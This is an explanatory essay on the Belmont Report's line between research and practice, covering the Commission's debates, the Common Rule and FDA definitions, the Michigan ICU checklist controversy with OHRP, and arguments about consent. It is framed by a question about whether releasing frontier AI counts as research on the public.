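# The Belmont line between research and practice, and whether releasing frontier AI is research on the public

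## What line does the Belmont Report draw between research and practice?

The Belmont Report is a short statement of ethical principles for research on human beings, written by a US federal commission in the late 1970s. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (now the Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS) published it in April 1979. Its opening part distinguishes "research", which needs ethics review in advance and usually the informed consent of the people studied, from "practice", the ordinary work of a doctor or therapist, which needs no such review. Federal rules on research still presuppose this distinction. The same act can count as either. A doctor may need only the patient's permission to try an unproven treatment, but must go to a committee before comparing two familiar treatments in a study. The distinction is also the starting point for a newer question about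 whether a company that releases an AI model, watches how the public uses it and then revises it is doing research on people or providing a service.

### Why Congress asked for a boundary

Two histories of abuse influenced the Commission's work: the Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners, which led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee syphilis study. At Tuskegee, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in rural Alabama and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. Robert Levine, the physician who drafted the Commission's definitions of research and practice, recalled that the Nazi experiments weighed more heavily in the 1970s (OHRP's *Robert Levine*, an interview recorded by the federal Office for Human Research Protections in 2004).

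The demand for a boundary came out of Senate hearings on human experimentation, which Edward Kennedy chaired from February to July 1973. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) reviewed the testimony in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* and found that Kennedy's opening complaint was largely about ordinary medicine. Kennedy argued that doctors had almost unlimited freedom in treating patients and that new techniques were spreading before anyone understood them properly. He asked whether the country could accept a system in which the individual physician alone judged whether an experimental procedure was safe.

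Jay Katz, a physician who taught at Yale Law School, worried instead that investigators were increasingly labeling their studies as therapy because the existing guidelines didn't cover therapy. He told Kennedy that somebody would have to settle "the boundaries between research and therapy". According to Beauchamp and Saghai, no other witness in five months of hearings spoke of boundaries, and Congress probably took the word from Katz.

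The National Research Act, which became law on July 12, 1974, created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, ethicists and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women. According to HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, the first topic on Congress's list was the boundary between research and "the accepted and routine practice of medicine". The charge therefore covered both doctors who tried unproven treatments on patients without supervision and investigators who escaped review by calling their research "treatment". The Commission dealt with the second problem far more fully.

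The main consequences of calling something research are review and informed consent. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee typically based at the investigators' hospital or university, examines the study before it starts. Informed consent means that people freely agree to take part after receiving and understanding adequate information about the study's purpose, procedures and risks. The Commission thought subjects might want to know considerably more than patients do, because subjects take on risk as volunteers rather than to get care they need.

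The Commission based these duties on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and it counts against choosing subjects because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate.

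### Part A, sentence by sentence

*The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1979) draws the distinction in the four short paragraphs of Part A. Its purpose is to determine which activities ought to undergo review for the protection of research subjects, so the Commission needed only a rule that committees could use to sort activities, rather than a full theory of medicine. The report gives two reasons the distinction gets blurred. Research and practice often happen together, as when a study evaluates a therapy, and people call any notable departure from standard treatment "experimental" without defining the term.

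The Belmont Report says that "for the most part", practice refers to interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that also have "a reasonable expectation of success". The activities it lists are diagnosis, preventive treatment and therapy. The Commission did not say how much evidence makes an expectation reasonable. A treatment with poor prospects fits the definition of practice badly, but that alone does not make it research. Some activities fit neither the definition of practice nor that of research.

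The Belmont Report defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which can take the form of theories, principles or statements of relationships. Generalizable knowledge means roughly findings meant to hold beyond the people or setting studied, though neither the Commission nor the later regulations defined the phrase. A blood test also produces new knowledge, but only about the patient tested.

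The report then says that research is "usually" described in a formal protocol, a written plan that sets out an objective and the procedures for reaching it. The word "usually" matters because if research required a protocol, an investigator could avoid review by not writing one. In a 1975 paper, which appears in the National Commission's *Appendix, Volume I, The Belmont Report*, Levine argued that an activity that otherwise fits the definition should count as research even without a plan, and that it should have one. Levine also removed words such as "critical" and "exhaustive" from the dictionary definition of research, so that studies would not escape committee review because they were badly designed.

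According to the third paragraph of Part A, a clinician who departs significantly from accepted practice is not necessarily doing research, even if the procedure is new or untested. The Commission added that radically new procedures should undergo formal research at an early stage, and it made medical practice committees, not IRBs, responsible for insisting on this.

The last paragraph covers activities that combine research and practice. When "there is any element of research in an activity", the activity should undergo review. Beauchamp and Saghai read this as closing the loophole Katz had described, since an investigator can no longer avoid review by pointing out, truthfully, that the patients are also receiving treatment.

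In 1975 Levine noted that doctors had come to favor some drugs for particular conditions, such as propranolol for high blood pressure, well before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved those uses. A doctor who prescribes propranolol to lower one patient's blood pressure, and adjusts the dose as the readings come in, is engaged in practice, however new the use. A clinic that randomly assigns its patients to propranolol or another accepted drug, to learn which works better in people like them, is doing research. That research needs review even if every patient receives a pill that a doctor might have chosen anyway.

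The drug is the same in both cases, and the risk may be nearly the same. Levine noted that a comparison of this kind usually brings the patient more tests and closer scrutiny. Levine also wanted patients to hear in advance that some doctors would consider one of the drugs plainly superior, and imagined a subject at a cocktail party meeting such a doctor, who asks "what sort of lunatic" recommended the other one. The activity is research because the clinic designed it to produce an answer about patients in general, not because of these differences for the patient.

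### What the Commission rejected

The Commission's formal discussion opened with a different view. Levine's paper of July 1975 began by claiming that nobody could divide the activities of health professionals into "mutually exclusive subsets" of research and practice. Levine thought people were already using two incompatible tests. Individual professionals went by intent. A doctor using the best available means to help a patient was practicing medicine, and one acting to develop new knowledge was doing research. Groups such as peer committees and regulators went by acceptance, and treated an activity as practice once they had approved it. By the second test, the FDA considered giving propranolol for high blood pressure before approval to be research, whatever the doctor intended.

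Levine's own proposal combined the two, defining research as any manipulation, observation or other study of people that someone undertook to develop new knowledge and that differed in any way from customary professional practice. An addendum of September 1975 went further and classed innovative therapy, meaning treatment that departs substantially from custom, as research. It recommended that such treatment generally go to an IRB and follow the standards of a proper study, except in emergencies with no alternative. If the Commission had adopted this, novelty would have been enough to bring a treatment under review.

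Many commissioners shared the concern behind the proposal. Beauchamp and Saghai found that they were alarmed by how much everyday care relied on treatments that nobody had properly validated. But that reliance also made a novelty rule hard to use. Levine conceded that doctors commonly "experiment" with doses to suit a patient, and that surgeons and psychotherapists routinely depart from standard methods, so the addendum had to be limited to substantial departures. A rule based on missing evidence would have applied even more widely, because it would have included old, customary treatments that were unproven.

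Politics was also a factor. Commissioner Robert Cooke, a physician, kept reminding colleagues that Congress had raised the boundary question because of unsupervised innovation. He also said that if the Commission's remit had extended to medical practice, it "never would have been born" because of the reaction in Congress and organized medicine.

Risk did not work as a criterion either. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress "lost its way" by assuming that research is inherently more hazardous than normal care. He and others thought that some innovative therapies might be more dangerous than a well-designed study. If they were right, a line based on risk would have required review for some treatments and exempted some studies. The Commission concluded that its responsibility was to research subjects, and it set aside the risks of practice.

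Beauchamp and Saghai show that the Commission never concluded that research is riskier than practice, or that practice needs no comparable regulation. It debated both questions and left them open, largely for political reasons. This history corrects a common reading of the Belmont Report, that practice is exempt from review because it is safe and proven. Beauchamp had written a paper for the Commission, so he is not a detached witness, but the account is based on dated drafts and meeting transcripts, and Cooke's remarks are hard to interpret any other way.

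Drawing the line by purpose was convenient, but there was also a moral argument for it, which Levine's 1975 paper sets out. A patient can ordinarily assume that the doctor is acting in the patient's interest, and can therefore leave decisions to the doctor. An investigator also wants knowledge, and may want it more than the subject's welfare. The subject is always at least partly a means to somebody else's end, and so can almost never delegate decisions with confidence. This argument doesn't depend on how dangerous the procedure is, so it can support review of even a nearly harmless study. It is weaker when practitioners also have other ends, such as money or reputation, because patients then can't trust them as safely either.

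Levine wanted to base the whole definition on intent, but told OHRP that the presence of Joseph Brady, a behavioral biologist, prevented this, because radical behaviorists do not concede that intent exists. The final text refers instead to what an activity is "designed" to do. This is still a test of purpose, but an outsider can check it against a plan, whereas Levine had already admitted that nobody can evaluate an intention until its owner states it. Some commissioners proposed other marks of research: whether the activity lends itself to statistical analysis, whether others could replicate it, the professional's relationship with the individual, and whether money changes hands. Levine resisted them all. The first two risked excluding exploratory work that has no firm plan at the start, and the others seemed to be consequences of calling something research, not reasons for doing so.

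Levine had defined research as the pursuit of new knowledge, but commissioners noticed that diagnosis also involves seeking new knowledge. So they invented the term "generalizable knowledge" for knowledge that applies beyond the case at hand, and adopted it with hardly any debate about its meaning. Beauchamp and Saghai, writing in 2012, found no careful analysis of the term in the Commission's deliberations, the regulations or the bioethics literature, although the entire distinction between research and practice depends on it.

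The Commission settled its position in February 1976, during a four-day meeting at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, from which the report takes its name. A subcommittee led by Donald Seldin, a professor of medicine, held that research and accepted practice are independent classes that may coexist but do not lie on a continuum. Levine, who had started from the opposite view, came to agree.

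The statement then went unused for more than a year before the staff put it at the front of the Belmont draft, and later drafts cut it from four pages to four paragraphs. One of the cut passages would have required practice committees to develop ways to systematically appraise insufficiently validated techniques already in use. A limited version of it survived in a separate Commission report on federally supported health services. The Belmont Report itself shows little of how much the commissioners worried about ordinary medicine.

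Defining practice as something done solely for the individual would exclude vaccination, which also protects other people, and blood donation, which gives the donor no medical benefit. Late in the process, in April 1978, the drafters inserted "for the most part" and added a footnote classing such interventions as practice that needs no review as research. Only the aim of generalizable knowledge makes an activity research, whether or not it benefits others.

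Looking back in 2004, Levine summed up the Commission's answer to Congress as "There is no boundary", and compared the assignment to finding the border between North Dakota and Nebraska, which do not touch. In Levine's view, confusion arises when people do research on a practice and lose track of the project's overall goal. Levine also admitted that the definition was never meant for some activities then in dispute, such as disease surveillance by public health agencies, or quality improvement in hospitals, where staff change things daily and measure whether they are doing better. Levine advised people to exempt such work openly and stop trying to redefine research to exclude it.

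### The footnote on social experimentation

Part A adds one more qualification in a footnote to the sentence about turning major innovations into formal research projects. The Commission thought that "social experimentation" might raise quite different problems from medical and behavioral studies, so it declined to set any policy on it for the time being and left the matter to a successor body.

The footnote does not define the term. The closest thing to a definition is in a paper that the psychologist Donald Campbell and a colleague, Joe Cecil, wrote for the Commission, published in *Appendix, Volume II, The Belmont Report*. They used the term for experiments done in social settings, rather than laboratories, to evaluate governmental or other social interventions. For example, a city might give a new benefit to some households and not to others to see what it achieves. Campbell and Cecil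 expected physical danger to be rare in such work, but people in the control group might fairly complain that they had missed out on something good, and participants' sensitive answers might reach prosecutors, gossips or blackmailers.

Campbell and Cecil had no doubt that this was research, and they wanted the rules to cover it whoever paid for it, including private and profit-making organizations. They also feared that full committee review of so much low-risk work would become a monstrous bureaucratic burden. Under their scheme, the investigator would file the proposal with a detailed affidavit that the study endangered nobody's rights, and could then usually begin at once. The board could examine the project at any time and stop it, and might fully review a random tenth of the projects begun this way. So the Commission had a detailed scheme in front of it when it declined to set a policy.

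In the 1975 paper, Levine raised a related problem within medicine. Levine listed changes to the health system itself, including prepaid group practices and computer programs that might order tests or carry out treatment decisions without consulting a physician, and asked when such a change stops being experimental and becomes routine. Levine also suggested that social scientists whose findings shape public policy are in a position like a doctor's, with society as the patient, and that "perhaps in some cases" society should have the chance to give informed consent. The paper does not propose how society would do that.

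None of this reached the final text. The footnote calls social experimentation "such research", so it doesn't support classing a social experiment as practice. It also contains nothing a review board could apply. The Commission left its successors to decide who could consent on behalf of a town, whether one person's refusal should count when an intervention reaches everybody, and which committee would have authority over a project unaffiliated with a hospital or university.

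## How does the law decide what counts as research on people?

The Belmont Report is a statement of principles. The binding text is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A). HHS based its regulations largely on the Belmont Report, and in 1991 fourteen other federal departments and agencies adopted identical rules. A revised version took general effect in January 2019. The rule defines "research" and "human subject" but not "practice". An activity that doesn't meet both definitions is outside the rule, however risky it is.

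### The tests in order

An institution must send a project to an IRB if the project is research, it involves human subjects, the federal government funds or otherwise covers it, the institution is "engaged" in it, and no exemption applies. These five conditions apply in order, so a project that fails one doesn't need to be tested against the rest.

Section 46.102 of HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Development, testing and evaluation all count if they have that aim. The surrounding program's label doesn't matter, since "some demonstration and service programs may include research activities". A clinic or a welfare office can therefore do research while serving people.

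The same section lists four kinds of activity "deemed not to be research": journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, information gathering by criminal justice agencies, and authorized national security operations. The word "deemed" suggests that some of these might otherwise fit the definition. For disease surveillance, the revised rule comes close to the open exemption Levine had advised. The surveillance clause mentions "increases in injuries from using consumer products", but it covers only work that a public health authority carries out, supports, requires or authorizes. A manufacturer that monitors its customers on its own initiative therefore can't rely on it. Hospital quality improvement, the other activity Levine worried about, is not on the list.

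A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains "identifiable private information". Interaction means communication or personal contact. Intervention includes physical procedures such as drawing blood, and also "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment that are performed for research purposes". An experiment such as Facebook's, which altered what users saw in their news feeds, fits that wording. Purpose is again part of the test, so if a hospital rearranges its wards to save money and a researcher later counts the falls, the rearrangement is not an intervention in this sense.

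Information is private if people supplied it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it won't become public, as with a medical record. It is also private if it concerns behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or can readily find out. Research using hospital records can therefore involve human subjects if the researcher receives them with names attached, but not if the researcher receives only totals. Agencies must reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, because methods of identifying people in a dataset keep improving.

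To fall under the Common Rule, research must also have a federal link. The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has made the rule applicable. An institution that takes federal research money gives a written "assurance" that it will comply, and in its guidance on quality improvement, HHS also treats research as covered when an assurance extends to it. A company that pays for its own study and has given no assurance is generally outside the Common Rule, even if the study is plainly research on people, though state law may still apply.

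The duties fall on institutions "engaged" in covered research, but the regulation doesn't define "engaged." The word's meaning matters most when one institution designs a project and others carry it out. An institution that leads a federally funded study must make sure that every collaborator engaged in the research has its own assurance.

Section 46.104 exempts eight categories of research, four of which matter most for studies of behavior and data. Surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behavior are exempt if the investigator records the results so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, or if disclosure could not reasonably harm the subjects' legal position, finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither condition holds, the study can still be exempt if an IRB does a limited review of its privacy protections.

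"Benign behavioral interventions" are exempt on similar terms, but only with adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and researchers must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions. If the study involves deception, subjects must agree in advance to being misled. The exemption therefore doesn't cover experiments on people who don't know they are in one.

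The exemption for secondary research covers the reuse of identifiable private information if the information is publicly available, or if the investigator records it without identifiers, does not contact the subjects and will not re-identify them. A separate exemption covers projects that federal agencies conduct or support to evaluate public benefit and service programs, provided the agency first lists the project publicly. This second exemption covers much of the "social experimentation" that the Commission left to its successors, and is the closest the current rule comes to a policy on it.

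These exemptions partly use the condition of the data as a stand-in for risk. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule*, a response by a group of academics to a 2015 draft of the revision, objected that risk depends on what a dataset contains and how it is used. After New York's taxi commission released supposedly anonymous trip records in answer to a freedom of information request, analysts used them to work out which drivers were probably Muslim, how much celebrities had tipped and who was likely visiting strip clubs. The group disagreed about whether the Common Rule should cover such work, but agreed that nobody should justify excluding it by claiming that public data are safe. The final text still exempts secondary research on publicly available information, whatever the information reveals.

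Research that meets every test and fits no exemption must go to an IRB before it starts. One experienced reviewer can approve a study without a committee meeting if it falls in certain listed categories and involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine checkup. The IRB can also waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm subjects' rights or welfare, and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, the investigators must give subjects more information afterward.

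### Working out what a project is "designed" to do

Most disputes are about the definition of research, whose two important terms are both hard to apply. HHS once tried to define one of them, generalizable knowledge. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's guide to the federal medical privacy rule, the department's draft of that rule described it as health knowledge that "can be applied to populations outside of the population served by" the organization concerned. The final version dropped this description, and institutions have supplied their own. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* defines the term as information expected to expand the knowledge base of a scholarly field. These definitions can conflict. If a national insurer discovers something that is true of all its members and nobody else, the discovery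 does not meet the draft HHS definition but might well expand a scholarly field's knowledge base.

The Commission's word "designed" stands in for intent, which reviewers infer from how a project is set up. NIH's *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), guidance from the National Institutes of Health for its own staff, shows how they do this now. The NIH office weighs purpose, level of risk and method case by case. A project is probably not research if it aims at immediate improvement within NIH, uses an intervention already established elsewhere, and will change as it goes along. It is research if any one of these is true: it randomizes participants between groups to make a comparison more trustworthy, it tests treatments beyond current science, it uses non-standard practices, or its evaluation changes care in a way that raises risk.

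This advice is workable, but it goes well beyond the regulation, whose definition of research doesn't mention risk or novelty. It is also not quite consistent, because NIH warns that hypothesis testing doesn't necessarily distinguish research from quality improvement, but its table comparing the two lists testing a hypothesis as the purpose of research. A reviewer is in effect inferring a project's purpose from signs that can conflict.

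HHS calls the intent to publish "an insufficient criterion" for deciding whether a project is research, though institutions often ask about it. People publish accounts of work that was never research because they think others will find it interesting, and some projects are research even though nobody plans to publish them. A publication test would also give an organization a reason to keep its findings secret, since that would exempt it from review. Plans to publish may still be some evidence of a project's aim.

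Most projects have more than one aim, and an aim to improve care does not rule out a research aim. HHS gives the example of a hospital that introduces an untested clinical intervention both to improve care and to gather scientific evidence of how well it works. That can be research on human subjects, which follows the Belmont Report's rule that "any element of research" calls for review. The rule leaves open whether reviewers must approve the intervention itself or only the collection of data about it, and the outcome of the Michigan case depended largely on that difference.

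### The FDA starts from the product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on review and consent. According to Marshall University's *What Constitutes Research*, these rules define research as an experiment that involves a "test article" and one or more human subjects, and that is subject to the agency's submission requirements. The FDA calls this a clinical investigation. A test article is a drug, medical device or other product that the agency regulates. The definition does not mention generalizable knowledge, and it applies no matter who funds the experiment, so a company that pays for its own drug trial still needs an IRB.

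The two definitions can give opposite answers. A doctor who obtains an unapproved drug purely to help one dying patient is not doing research under the Common Rule, because the doctor is not seeking general knowledge. But the FDA still requires permission for the drug and normally IRB review. A federally funded study of whether reminders get nurses to wash their hands falls outside the FDA's definition because it involves no test article, but the Common Rule may apply.

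Regulators can apply the FDA's test more easily because they can look up whether a product is approved instead of having to infer someone's intent. The test also covers some untested treatments that the Belmont line does not. But it applies only to products the agency regulates. Neither a new way of organizing a ward nor a surgeon's new technique with approved instruments is a test article.

### The Michigan checklist

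Patients in intensive care often have a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cited an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in US intensive care units (ICUs), with up to 28,000 deaths. Peter Pronovost, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, led a project with Michigan's hospital association to reduce these infections. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of HHS, provided most of the money.

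The program promoted five steps that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended: wash hands, use full sterile barriers when inserting the line, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove catheters that are no longer needed. The project added a way to get staff to follow them. Each unit named a doctor and a nurse as team leaders, stocked a cart with the supplies and used a checklist, and staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step unless it was an emergency. The hospitals reported their infections every month.

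Of 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 supplied data, covering 375,757 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a line in for one day). The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 0 within three months of the program's start. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, when the rate in the statistical model was 66% below baseline.

Pronovost and colleagues were cautious about saying the program caused the improvement. They had not randomized the units, because every team wanted the program and its own choice of starting date, and 48 of the 103 units contributed no baseline figures. But among the 53 units that reported continuously from the start, the modeled fall was even larger, and it lasted. The program very probably worked, though the design can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

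The paper also stated that the investigators had not sought informed consent because "the study was considered exempt from review". Someone complained in writing to OHRP. Hopkins replied that its own part of the project was exempt research and that the Michigan hospitals had done quality improvement.

In July, OHRP (2007) rejected both claims. It found that carrying out the safety program, collecting data on the patients and surveying the staff were together non-exempt research on human subjects. Both the patients and the staff were subjects, and Hopkins had therefore broken the rules on review and consent. OHRP added that "quality improvement activities can also be research activities". The exemption Hopkins had used did not apply, because at the time it covered only existing data, and the university's IRB had received the application in September 2003, six months before data collection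 began.

OHRP's letter shows how a regulator infers intent. The cover of the grant application was marked "Yes" for human subjects research. The application to the Hopkins IRB set out hypotheses and a plan to "implement and evaluate" the interventions. Pronovost's request to add hospitals elsewhere went to the IRB as an amendment, which OHRP took to mean that he regarded the intervention as part of the research. The published paper referred throughout to the "study intervention". Much of this evidence is wording, so a team that ran the same program but called it quality improvement throughout would have given OHRP far less to quote, although the baseline measurements and the planned comparison would still have been there.

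OHRP (2007) recorded that by November Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend all activities on the project until an IRB approved them, and that data collection had stopped. In *A Lifesaving Checklist*, published in the *New York Times*, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande (2007) then called the ruling "bizarre and dangerous" and wrote that OHRP had shut the program down. OHRP replied in January that it had never prohibited hospitals from using the checklist to improve care, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. OHRP was right on that narrow point, since it was the data collection that stopped, on Hopkins's instruction. But OHRP had also ruled that implementing the program was itself research, so a cautious hospital lawyer could easily have concluded that the checklist needed permission too.

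OHRP defended its ruling by pointing to the study's purpose, which was to learn whether the intervention reduced infections. This "had not previously been proven", according to a statement in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*. The five steps had evidence behind them, but nobody knew whether a statewide program could get busy staff to follow them, or how far infections would fall if it did. The project asked a general question and answered it systematically. OHRP's reading of the regulation is therefore hard to fault, and the awkward result comes from the regulation's definition of research.

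In February, OHRP (2008) closed the case. Hopkins had reported that the interventions were now proven, that the hospitals were using them only for clinical reasons, and that the university received only de-identified data. OHRP agreed that Hopkins was "no longer engaged in human subjects research" and needed no IRB approval to continue, although the IRB had approved the work in January. OHRP also said that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent, so a single reviewer could probably have approved it in 2003 without requiring anyone to ask patients for consent. Ivor Pritchard, OHRP's acting director, said in a public statement that the regulations "provide great flexibility and should not have inhibited this activity" (OHRP (2008)).

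O'Reilly (2008) reported in the American Medical Association's newspaper that people widely viewed the decision as a reversal. In The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research*, Pritchard explained that it was not a reversal, because by then the hospitals had adopted the program as a proven standard of practice and it was no longer a research intervention. OHRP never withdrew its finding about the original project. On this account, the study's success turned the program from research into practice, even though bedside care did not change.

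A further letter made this explicit. Pronovost wanted to take the five-part program to other states and asked in advance how the rules would apply. That July, OHRP (2008) divided the plan into pieces and gave each a different answer:

| Part of the plan | Is it research? | Does it involve human subjects? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals adopt the program to improve care | No | Does not arise | Outside the rule |
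| Hopkins analyzes each hospital's infection totals | Yes | No, because Hopkins gets no identifiable information and nobody intervenes for research purposes | Outside the rule |
| Hopkins analyzes anonymous staff surveys | Yes | Yes | Exempt |

To decide whether the program itself is part of the research, OHRP told project leaders to ask, hospital by hospital, whether they had started it "for a research purpose", or had altered or controlled it to answer a research question. If not, the program is separable and only the data collection needs checking. The same checklist can therefore be research in one hospital and ordinary care in another, with no way for patients to tell which. It is research where the staff agreed to delay the start so that investigators could make a comparison, and ordinary care where they simply began using it.

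After the letter, OHRP issued standing guidance, which was online by January 2009. The guidance is not binding, but OHRP still describes it as its general thinking. HHS now starts from the position that most quality improvement is not research. One of its examples is a group of hospitals that adopts a procedure "known to reduce pharmacy prescription error rates" and checks its charts to see whether errors have fallen. By contrast, an untested intervention with a double purpose may need review. The Commission refused to treat a procedure as research merely because it was untested, but in quality improvement, novelty now serves as evidence of intent, and the classification depends heavily on whether an intervention is "known" to work or "untested."

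### Why go by purpose at all?

The best defense of the purpose test is that people can apply it before they know how a project will turn out. Covered research may not begin until an IRB has approved it, so the rule needs a criterion that works on a plan. The harm a project will eventually do isn't known at that stage. Expected risk is more useful, but when something is untested, the size of the risk is often unknown too. A project's purpose is usually evident on paper, from a hypothesis, a comparison group or a grant application. Risk matters later in the process, when it determines whether a project gets a full committee or one reviewer, and whether the IRB can waive consent.

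The Michigan case shows that applying the test in advance doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same answer. Pronovost asked for the exemption for studies of public benefit programs, but the Hopkins IRB granted the one for existing data. The university later argued that the hospitals' part was not research at all, and OHRP disagreed with all of them. In 2014, OHRP drafted guidance because institutions were applying the rules inconsistently to randomized studies of ordinary medical practices. *Research on Medical Practices (ROMP)*, a later study of IRB staff's attitudes, reported that the guidance was still unfinished and the inconsistencies persisted.

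The main objection to defining research by its purpose is that purpose corresponds to neither risk nor consent. A patient whose doctor followed the checklist in 2004 was a research subject, while a patient treated the same way in 2008 was not, though the second patient was no safer. The rules required the first patient's consent unless an IRB waived it, which OHRP later thought an IRB probably could have done, but they required nothing for the second. *The patient's perspective on the need for informed consent*, by Kaplan, Gombosev and colleagues, points out that similar projects can go ahead as research or as quality improvement, and patients are generally unaware of the distinction. People who want to know when a hospital changes how it treats them have the same reason to want this whether or not the hospital intends to learn something general.

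Gawande also argued that efforts to improve care had escaped the research rules in the past "because they hadn't been scientific", and that the authorities stepped in once the work became systematic and effective. A hospital that changed its procedures without measuring the results would have had nothing to submit. Gawande overstated how burdensome the rules had to be, since expedited review and a waiver were probably available. But a hospital that measures its results still has to find the right form, persuade a reviewer and risk being wrong, all of which it could avoid by not measuring.

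Waivers and exemptions ease the requirements for nearly harmless research, but they don't protect people exposed to a risky change that nobody designed as a study. The Common Rule lets agency heads extend its requirements to "research activities" it would not otherwise cover, but not to other activities.

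## Should research need stricter consent than equally risky treatment?

A clinic that compares two standard blood pressure drugs by assigning them at random needs a committee's review and, unless the committee waives it, each patient's formal consent. A doctor who prescribes one of the same drugs out of habit usually needs only the patient's agreement. Defenders of this difference think studying a patient changes what the doctor owes that patient, even when the pill is the same. Critics would base consent requirements only on the risk or burden each patient faces and how much the choice matters to the patient.

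### What studying someone does to them

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for strict rules in "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969). Jonas was new to the subject, and his essay grew out of a 1968 conference of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, held after the physician Henry Beecher had exposed a series of unethical studies. According to Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, Beecher had hoped to protect legitimate research rather than subject it to strict regulation.

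Jonas thought the main wrong in experimenting on a person was turning them into a thing, or a "sample", rather than using them as a means, which people do to one another all the time. An employee serves the employer's ends but is still doing a real job. Jonas argued that a research subject is passive and stands in for something else, since the investigator acts on this body to learn about bodies in general. The President's Council on Bioethics discussed Jonas's essay at its *Sixth Meeting* (2002) and read into the record this passage, which an abridged reprint had left out.

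A patient on an operating table is as passive as a research subject, but the surgeon acts for the patient's sake. Jonas thought a signed consent form couldn't make up for this difference. The subject also had to share the purpose of the research and want it to succeed. He concluded that investigators should recruit first among those who understand the work best, starting with other scientists, and turn last to the poor, the captive and the sick. They should use patients only in studies of the patients' own disease.

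Jonas also answered people who pointed to the lives research would save. He argued that medical progress is an optional goal. Slower progress against a disease would be a misfortune for people who have it, but in his view society would survive that, and might not survive losing the moral values that ruthless research would erode.

Jonas's argument is most convincing when research clearly departs from care, as when investigators give a healthy volunteer an untested drug or take an extra biopsy from a sick patient. It is less convincing for the blood pressure study, where both groups get real treatment for their own illness and nobody is only a sample. The claim that progress is optional also depends on existing care being acceptable. If doctors are already harming patients with treatments that don't work, finding this out is closer to stopping an injury than to making an optional improvement.

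The other main defense is Levine's argument that an investigator's loyalty is divided between the subject and the search for knowledge. Jansen (2024), in *Pragmatic Clinical Research, Informed Consent, and Clinical Equipoise*, makes this more precise by defining an activity's "orienting purpose" as the one that prevails when its purposes conflict. In research that purpose is knowledge, because investigators minimize risks to their subjects only as far as the scientific design allows. A doctor who enters a patient's results in a research database is still practicing medicine, as long as collecting the data never compromises the patient's care.

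This worry led to the traditional advice that doctors who are also investigators shouldn't ask their own patients to join a study. The patient may find it hard to refuse, and may assume the doctor is recommending the study as treatment. Morain, Joffe and Largent, in *When Is It Ethical for Physician-Investigators to Seek Consent*, think several features of contemporary research are reasons to reconsider the advice.

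### Patients who take research for care

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues coined the term "therapeutic misconception" for the mistaken assumption that a study's procedures serve the patient's own medical needs. In 1987 they reported on interviews with patients who had joined psychiatric studies. Of 80 patients, 55 had no idea that the study would assign their treatment by chance, and 32 said the assignment would depend on what they needed.

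This finding supports stricter consent without any claim about risk. In ordinary care, patients who assume that their doctor is choosing what seems best for them are usually right, so a short conversation may be enough. In a randomized study that assumption is false, and someone has to correct it before the patient's agreement means much. Jansen adds that the people running a trial have a reason not to correct it, because disillusioned patients are harder and more expensive to recruit. Many patients are also unrealistically optimistic about what they will gain. Jansen thinks this raises the possibility of exploitation, since most trial participants join mainly because they expect to benefit.

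There is good evidence that the misconception exists, but patients make a similar mistake outside research. Many assume that a doctor's choice of treatment rests on solid evidence, when it may come from habit or from the hospital's purchasing contract. If a false belief about why a patient is getting a treatment makes consent defective, then some consent to ordinary treatment is defective too. The misconception calls for a clearer explanation that chance will decide the treatment. It doesn't by itself show that a study needs a long consent form or review by a full committee.

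### The complaint about double standards

In 1975 the British paediatrician Richard Smithells complained that he needed permission to give a drug to half of his patients, but not to give it to them all. A doctor can give a new drug to every patient without asking a committee, even though this exposes twice as many people to it and leaves no comparison group that could reveal whether it is doing harm.

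A defender of the rules can reply that the doctor who treats everybody believes the drug is best for each patient, while the one who treats half lets chance decide who gets it. Their motives do differ, but that difference protects patients only if the first doctor's belief has some basis.

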